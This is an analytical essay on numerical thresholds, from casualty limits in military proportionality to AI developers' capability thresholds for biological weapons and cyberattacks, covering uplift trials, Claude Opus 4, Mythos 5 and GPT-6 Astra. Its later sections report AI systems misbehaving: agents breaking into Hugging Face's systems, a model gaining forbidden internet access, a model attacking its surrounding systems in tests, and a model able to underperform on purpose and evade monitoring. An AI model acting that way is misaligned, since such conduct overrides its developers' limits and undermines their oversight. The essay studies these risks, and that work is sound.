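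A common limit would make officers more consistent, but it would treat the headquarters and the air base alike, although the experts treated them differently. Separate limits would again require someone to put a number on each target's military value. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, had hoped experts would help establish how many civilian deaths a given military value could justify, but they could not.

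The researchers and their colleagues have drawn different lessons from this. *In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 follow-up article, expresses doubt that experts can give soldiers practical guidance and proposes understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. The Israeli lawyer Amichai Cohen thinks the law should concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. This is easier to enforce because a court can check whether an officer sought an estimate and considered alternatives. But an officer could follow every step and still approve an attack that most people would call excessive.

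### When every strike passes and the total is intolerable

A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not cap the total number of civilians killed in a war. If all 28,198 coalition strikes had killed ten civilians each, none would have exceeded a cut-off of ten, and about 282,000 civilians would have died. The legal test of proportionality has a similar gap because it also applies to one attack at a time.

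Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, argue that no existing rule deals adequately with the total harm done in a war. The rules on going to war also require proportionality, but lawyers often apply them only to the initial decision to use force. Those rules may not apply to a war between a state and an armed group, the most common type of modern conflict. The war in Gaza was of this type. *Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford, 2025) reports that the Health Ministry had counted 67,075 people killed and 169,430 injured by 3 October 2025, together more than a tenth of the pre-war population. These totals are not enough to determine how many of the individual strikes were proportionate.

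Strikes that are each proportionate can add up to a disproportionate war. Even if the good achieved by each strike outweighs its harm, the total good may not outweigh the total harm, because the military advantages may not add up. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each of which kills one junior fighter and five civilians. Each strike, considered alone, weakens the enemy a little. But if the enemy replaces every dead fighter within a month, the campaign may have killed 5,000 civilians and achieved almost nothing.

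The harms can also grow faster than the number of strikes. Losing one of a city's ten power stations may cause short blackouts, while losing all ten may shut down its hospitals and water supply. If commanders give themselves the benefit of the doubt in every borderline case, small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one. Each death matters fully from the start, unlike a grain in the sorites argument, but nobody is responsible for adding up the deaths.

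Lubell and Cohen propose that states assess the overall harm against their strategic objectives throughout a war. They call this strategic proportionality and argue that the law should adopt it, with some basis in what states already do. Under their proposal, a government might have to change its methods or reduce its aims even if every strike so far has been lawful. Bohrer and Osiel likewise argue that proportionality means different things for a single engagement, an operation and a whole war.

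A cumulative number could prompt such a review. For example, a government could require its cabinet to reconsider a campaign after every 500 estimated civilian deaths. The reported Israeli limit of 500 also applied to a total, but it reset each day, so over 30 days it would have allowed strikes to endanger 15,000 civilians.

### Forbidding, permitting and referring upward

The effect of a limit depends heavily on what an officer must do on each side of it. A cut-off of ten could work in any of these ways:

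| What the number does | Strike expected to kill 8 civilians | Strike expected to kill 12 civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | The officer judges whether the deaths would be excessive | Nobody may approve it |
| Permits | The officer may approve it without further judgement | The officer judges whether the deaths would be excessive |
| Refers upward | The officer judges whether the deaths would be excessive | A senior officer judges whether the deaths would be excessive |

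A fixed limit that forbids strikes expected to cause more than a set number of civilian casualties protects civilians even from a commander who would ignore the law. But like a ceiling on the ratio of civilians to combatants, it also rules out some justified strikes unless the army sets it very high.

A limit that permits any attack within it makes decisions quick and predictable, and it protects officers from blame. But it can also permit an attack that kills eight civilians for a trivial target, which the legal test of proportionality would forbid. Any limit above zero has this problem, because even one death can be excessive if the attack achieves nothing.

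When strikes above a casualty threshold are referred to a more senior officer, officers apply the same test above and below it. An error of one or two deaths in the estimate therefore does much less damage. If staff expect 11 deaths instead of 9, the strike needs further approval, but it can still get it if the case is good. It also matters less whether the threshold is 10 or 12. Based on the experiment, one way to choose the threshold is to set it at about the point where experts begin to disagree, which for the headquarters would be somewhere near 30 deaths.

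Referral also has drawbacks. The coalition averaged about 24 strikes a day against Islamic State, so a very low cut-off could have given senior commanders more cases than they could examine properly. A target may also escape while an officer waits for an answer. Senior officers may not judge better than junior ones, either. They usually have more experience and can see more of the campaign, but Adams cites research suggesting that power can affect people's tolerance of risk and capacity for empathy.

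A referral limit can also come to serve as permission to strike. This happens if junior officers stop judging the strikes below it, or if senior officers approve everything above it. An army could check for the first problem by reviewing a random sample of strikes that were not referred, and for the second by recording how many requests senior officers refuse.

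## Biological weapons thresholds and models that could not be ruled out

AI developers usually define their thresholds for biological weapons in words rather than numbers, and they cannot directly test whether a model would help someone build such a weapon. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with stricter safeguards while admitting that they did not know whether it had crossed the threshold.

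### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in acquiring, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

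A model that crossed the threshold needed safeguards that Anthropic called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. For Opus 4, these included classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company's policy required the same safeguards for a model that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

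Anthropic relied mainly on rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in tests, which show that a model has crossed it, are harder to run because they usually require trials with people.

Anthropic ran one small trial with people, which it described in Opus 4's system card, a published report on the model's testing. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25 per cent on average and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and one of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The result was in the acceptable range,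 but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

This was reasonable, because 2.53 was an estimate from at most 20 people. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 percentage points. Even if that margin describes the spread among participants rather than the uncertainty of the average, with nine people in each group the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.8 to 3.6. The true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

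The upper limit was impossible to reach, so the trial could not have shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, however good the plans were. Five times the control group's score would have been 125 per cent. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of at least 0.8, would have required a score of 105 per cent if it meant 80 percentage points. *Claude 4 You* quotes a reply to the objection about the fivefold criterion, in which someone apparently from Anthropic concedes that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and adds that the company measures uplift in many ways.

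The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was an earlier model |
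| Four sets of biology research questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's specialists also questioned the model directly. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic had no formula for combining these results. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored between 50 and 80 per cent on both virology tasks, a range meant to prompt further evaluation. Anthropic nevertheless judged Sonnet 4 below the threshold, partly because its ratio in the planning trial was only 1.70.

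The decision on Opus 4 depended both on these results and on an earlier plan. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to apply the stricter safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready and to start improving them. It also said it might remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

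Anthropic still had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic did have a higher capability threshold, the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and judged Opus 4 to be far below it. But Anthropic wrote in the system card that the work on how such programmes might use a model was preliminary.

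### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out web tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the company treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without extensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI trained the system to refuse suspicious requests and sent potentially unsafe ones to experts for review.

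The published evidence was limited. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the system answered four of ten questions correctly on one biology test, compared with 1.5 for an earlier model. This is a clear improvement, but it is hard to tell from ten questions how much more a novice could achieve with the system's help. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with a trial measuring how much a model helps people.

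The two companies described their uncertainty differently. Anthropic applied the safeguards but left open whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated its system as High, and used almost the same wording for its next major model, GPT-5. The High label can therefore apply both to models that OpenAI believes have crossed the threshold and to models for which it cannot rule this out, so readers cannot tell from the label alone how strong the evidence was.

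The companies also used different baselines, with OpenAI using the tools of 2021 and Anthropic the resources of 2023. Suppose 10 novices in 100 would succeed with the 2021 tools, 14 with the 2023 resources, and 20 with a new model. The model doubles the success rate against OpenAI's baseline but raises it by only about 40 per cent against Anthropic's. The companies could then agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model's help was significant.

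### A trial with 153 novices

A written plan is a weak proxy for success in a laboratory, where people need practical skills that are hard to put into words. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants. The pilot found no sign that Claude helped, but the group without Claude also did surprisingly well. Anthropic was by then helping to fund a larger study, which appears to be *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

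The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

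The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

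Other results favoured the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all the participants. Its members also got further through the tasks even when they did not finish, and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

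If 10 in 100 novices would complete a typical task using only the internet, the best estimate is that about 14 would complete it with AI models. The interval runs from about 7 to 26, so the models could hinder novices or more than double their success rate. The analysis gives an 85.5 per cent probability that the models help at all.

The trial is weak evidence that AI models gave no significant help. The researchers planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

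The trial does provide some evidence against very large effects, since its credible interval excludes a threefold improvement on a typical task. But the participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, which might be where a real attacker would need most help. They also had only four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. All the models in the trial date from mid-2025 or earlier, and both models and people's skill in using them have since improved, so the trial provides little evidence about the risk from late-2026 models.

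Even with a perfect measurement, people could disagree about whether a 1.42-fold improvement matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he would not worry much about an improvement of that size, but worries about something like a tenfold acceleration or about models enabling people to do what they could not do before. Someone who thinks about how many people might attempt an attack could reasonably consider 1.42 significant.

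### Putting numbers on "material"

The Frontier Model Forum found that six companies all used "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe the level of help that concerned them, and that developers had to use judgement to apply these words. Amazon's threshold, for example, was expert-level instruction that gave a non-expert "material uplift" and let them reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

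In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights proposed a way to make such a test explicit. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, first define who counts as a non-expert, using the courses a person has taken, and limit the test to attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. They then replace the vague parts of the threshold with separate criteria:

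- **Material uplift.** Access to the model must raise experts' ratings of a plan by at least 10 per cent of the rating scale, and the difference must be statistically significant. This must hold both when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to improve an existing one.
- **Expert-level instruction.** Experts must rate at least 10 per cent of the sampled conversations as equal to teaching by someone with a relevant doctorate.
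- **Practical instruction.** More than 70 per cent of the plans written with the model must involve at least one technical instruction from it.
- **Reliability.** The average estimated chance that the plans would succeed must exceed a level based on past attempts at real attacks.

The researchers tested an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote plans but did not carry them out. The model gave enough practical instruction to meet that criterion for all four weapon types, but the other results varied.

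| Type of weapon | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | Met on one of two measures |
| Biological | 19% | No | Not met |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Met |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | Not met |

Only the radiological results met all the criteria. After the developers retrained the model and updated its filters, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

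With "material" defined, anyone can check whether a result qualifies, but the 10 per cent in the definition is still a choice. After discussions with experts, the researchers set two of their other limits at 10 per cent for expert-level instruction and 70 per cent for practical instruction.

Requiring statistical significance also resolves doubt in favour of finding no material uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8 per cent of the AI group completed one task, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The gain of 13.5 percentage points would have met a 10-point requirement. However, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if the models had no effect, which narrowly misses the usual limit of 5. A rule that requires significance would therefore treat this as no material uplift, even though a larger trial with the same success rates would have reached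 significance. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the same uncertainty would have been a reason to apply safeguards.

The planning trial of Opus 4 would probably have had opposite results under the two approaches. The gain of 38 percentage points is nearly four times what Gupta and colleagues require, and it would be statistically significant if Anthropic's margins describe the spread among participants. But participants who used Opus 4 scored less than 2.8 times the control score, which was Anthropic's limit. Anthropic did not test whether Opus 4 could improve existing plans, so the trial could not have met the full criterion.

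Gupta and colleagues soften their rule by recommending safeguards and retesting for a model that exceeds any of the supporting criteria, even without material uplift. Their model met that condition for all four types of weapon.

### Known and novel weapons

The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, put less weight on whether a model had crossed a particular threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary by hugobowne. The policy still had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

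A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. This threshold is close to the one that Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model released in 2026, had probably crossed CB-1, and it now treats several models as having this ability.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes it as the ability to let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview below this threshold. According to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, the model tended to over-engineer its plans and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

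The difference between helping experts and replacing them became important in June 2026. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

A model can help a weapons programme significantly without replacing its specialists. Suppose a programme with ten leading specialists would need three years to develop a novel weapon, and a model reduces this to two. The programme finishes a year sooner but still needs its specialists. On this reading, the model would cross CB-2 only if it let an equally well-funded programme succeed without them.

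It is less clear that Mythos 5 would have stayed below the 2025 threshold for state programmes. That threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" such programmes, and one of its examples was "substantially accelerating existing processes". A model that saves the imaginary programme a year might well qualify. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because a well-resourced threat actor need not be a state, and "significantly" may be weaker than "substantially". But the change from helping experts to replacing them probably made the higher threshold harder to reach.

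Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism. He writes that Anthropic narrowed its definition to the replacement of scarce human expertise and "moved some goalposts" when it assessed Mythos 5. He accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable scenario to focus on, but he doesn't think it should be the only one. The review of Mythos 5.1, a later model, describes the assessment somewhat more broadly, as covering whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate their work.

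Anthropic's main defence is that the model has poor strategic judgement. That weakness matters if an attacker relies on the model to run a whole project. Mowshowitz replies that a team may be stuck on only one or two problems, and that a single conversation could then make a large difference. His objection is particularly strong for a well-resourced team, whose own experts could supply the judgement that the model lacks. It is weaker if most such teams are held back by poor judgement rather than particular technical problems.

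The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they criticized the evidence. The conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that, on one automated test, Anthropic had given the model too few resources to show its full ability. They found no sign that anyone outside the company had checked the conclusion using the unpublished evidence.

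Mowshowitz also objects to changing a threshold as a model approaches it. He expects AI companies to revise or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way. But a company's promise to act at a certain point gives outsiders little assurance if the company can later move that point. He acknowledges, though, that a company that can never relax a rule has a reason to make its rules weak from the start.

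Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which Mowshowitz reviews, also estimated the risk from novel weapons directly. It put the chance that a given actor attempts to develop one at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for a single actor. Anthropic's high estimate of the overall risk was 1 in 50 per decade, which would correspond to about ten such actors. Anthropic also cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low. The estimates show the size of the harm at stake more clearly than the word "significantly" does, but the highest estimate of the overall risk is 400 times the lowest.

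The decision about CB-2 made little immediate difference to most users, because Anthropic had already placed strict biological classifiers on Mythos 5. It matters more if the model is stolen, because a state that stole it could run it without the classifiers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's security measures were still not designed to stop states.

Safeguards can also fail without theft. The Risk Report disclosed that some of the traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers had run without biological classifiers for almost a year. This traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

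## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached it, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. This doubt ended sooner than the doubts about biological weapons, partly because testers can safely let a model attack real software in a laboratory.

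### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines both cyber levels in words.

| Level | What the model can do | Or |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Automate finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| Critical | Without human intervention, develop working zero-day exploits for flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Devise and carry out "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |

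A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and a hardened system has extra protections against attack. The vague words are "reasonably", "relevant", "many", "hardened", "critical" and "novel". For example, a home router with its factory password is clearly not hardened and a well-defended bank server clearly is, but an office laptop with last month's updates could be a borderline case. "All severity levels" is ambiguous rather than vague, since it could mean that each system must have flaws of every severity, or only that the flaws in all the systems together must cover every severity.

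*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It also objected that a dangerous model could fall short of High, because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before automating their work. OpenAI's wording partly addresses this objection. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyber operations, and the two kinds of automation in the table are only examples of how it might do so.

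OpenAI sets scores on automated tests that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. The framework does not list a separate finding for a model that might have crossed, but OpenAI is supposed to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross.

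### From precaution to classification

According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High level, although none had yet. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. This was a precaution, like the one it had taken in biology.

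OpenAI's August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), placed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. Preliminary results for Astra were strong enough that OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was at the Critical level. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

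OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the break-in and the doubt about Astra. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Because OpenAI cited both reasons, it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the threshold.

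| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused work that fell short of the new security requirements |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Kept its largest training run on hold and announced changes to the framework |
| 28 August | May be Critical | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Critical | Announced limits on access to the strongest cyber functions |
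| 3 September | Critical | Began the release |

### The evidence that Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the results come from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code, with four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Exploiting software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
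| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test with 41 publicly known flaws. OpenAI warned that the model may have learned about these flaws in training, so the company built another test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

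These comparisons show that Astra was stronger than a High model, but not that it reached the Critical threshold. The system card gives passing scores for biology tests, such as the 80th percentile of experts, but no comparable score for the Critical cyber threshold.

The most direct evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also produced a working exploit for a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

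Astra's attack on the browser is a borderline case even for the phrase "without human intervention". Nobody told Astra how to carry out the attack, but people noticed that the target was too easy and asked it to try again. Whether the attack counts as autonomous depends on whether "intervention" means only technical help or includes any new instruction.

Irregular's findings give less support to the classification. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If "hardened" in OpenAI's threshold means having every available protection, these results count against calling Astra Critical. If it means having the strong protections typical of a well-maintained commercial product, they support it. The results may also differ from OpenAI's partly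 because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents and work for many hours. More testing could show whether this extra effort explains the difference, but it would not settle what "hardened" means.

OpenAI's announcement of 1 September summarised its conclusion in looser terms than the threshold, saying that Astra could exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This leaves out the requirements that the systems be critical and that the flaws cover all severity levels. It also allows for some human intervention, since it rules out only guidance at each step. The published evidence fits this summary better than the full definition. Still, if OpenAI was wrong to call Astra Critical, the main downside is unnecessary safeguards, which is probably a much smaller mistake than releasing a Critical model with too few.

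The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning. Working with little time, it found capabilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra did so. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when instructed to. This barely weakens the Critical finding, because a model cannot fake a working exploit. But it makes low scores weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold, including the scores that led OpenAI to place Astra below High in AI self-improvement.

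### What the label changed

Most of the restrictions on developing Astra began while its classification was still in doubt. After 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. For other models at least as capable as Sol, it required this monitoring only in reinforcement learning and evaluations. OpenAI estimated that monitoring required about 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. By the time it classified Astra as Critical, these controls were in place and a large training run had resumed.

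With this approach, OpenAI did not have to wait for certainty. But it still had to decide how strong the early results must be before it could no longer rule out Critical, and its framework gives no number for that either.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Later tests suggest that Astra may already have been Critical on 7 August, yet some development continued. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet classified the model, that the work followed stricter controls, and that the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards. This reply is reasonable if those controls already met the framework's standard for Critical models, but the framework describes that standard in much less detail than the one for High models.

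In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. OpenAI's rule is less strict. The company may release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it judged that Astra's safeguards did. The question is then how much remaining risk is acceptable. The commentary on the 2025 framework had already objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

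OpenAI reported that, in testing, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. At that rate, about 85 of every 1,000 attempts would get past the model. If other safeguards stopped 95 per cent of those, about four would succeed. Whether four is few enough depends on what the attackers obtain and how often they can try again. The framework sets no limit on the number of successful attempts.

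OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. The capability threshold would stay the same, but models that crossed it would need weaker safeguards than before.

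### Degrees of access

At launch, OpenAI gave users different levels of access to Astra's abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could use it to review code for security problems but not to create exploits.

| User | Access to cyber functions |
|---|---|
| Small group of testers | Advanced security work from the start |
| Trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Advanced defensive work at a later stage |
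| Ordinary users | Defensive tasks such as code review |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | Fewer tasks than ordinary users |

Astra either meets the Critical threshold or doesn't, but access to it comes in several levels, which makes the threshold's exact position less important. If OpenAI were unsure whether a future model was Critical, it could block only the functions that caused the doubt and release the rest. Misjudging the model's level would then have less serious consequences than if OpenAI could only release the whole model or withhold it.

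Dividing access also creates borderline cases. A program's owner and an attacker may send identical requests to find a flaw in it. OpenAI has to distinguish between users and between tasks, and it expects to make mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

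Limits on users also do not stop a model from taking harmful action on its own during development. OpenAI therefore tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added that Astra's lack of failures in such tests does not show that it is reliable in other settings.

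### The rewriting of the framework

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August, but two weeks later it still used the 2025 definition to classify Astra. No new version seems to have appeared by late November 2026. As recently as May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) had described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

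OpenAI wants the new version to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company denied that its stricter measures were only a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin points out that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is also a reason not to rely on capability thresholds alone, because safeguards that start at a certain level come too late if the developer underestimates the model.

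### Safety reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a process that depends less on such estimates. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research in isolated environments to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before release to outsiders. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what it can access. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

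Suppose OpenAI decided that "many" systems meant ten, and tested one model that could exploit nine and another that could exploit eleven. Under the 2025 framework, only the second would meet that part of the Critical definition and need Critical safeguards during development. Under stage-by-stage reviews, reviewers would probably require similar protections for both because the models are so similar. But reviewers would still have to decide what is "sufficient", and outsiders would lose a stated point at which they can expect OpenAI to stop. OpenAI could keep that point by using the fixed levels as a minimum and letting reviewers add protections below and above them.

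On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access despite OpenAI's restrictions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

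OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, so their value to outsiders depends on who can check them. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its work from inside. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and gives assessors some of the internal resources its researchers use. Their initial work covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they can check more directly whether the protections are sufficient than whether OpenAI has assigned a model the right capability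 level.

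## Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research includes a number, whereas OpenAI defines its Critical cyber threshold entirely in words. Anthropic meets its threshold if capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Within a week, Anthropic had published a judgement that its newest model had not met the threshold and had told investors that the company had met it.

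### The wording in July 2026

If AI speeds up AI research, other dangerous capabilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, therefore sets a threshold for systems that can do, or greatly speed up, the work of a large, first-rate research team.

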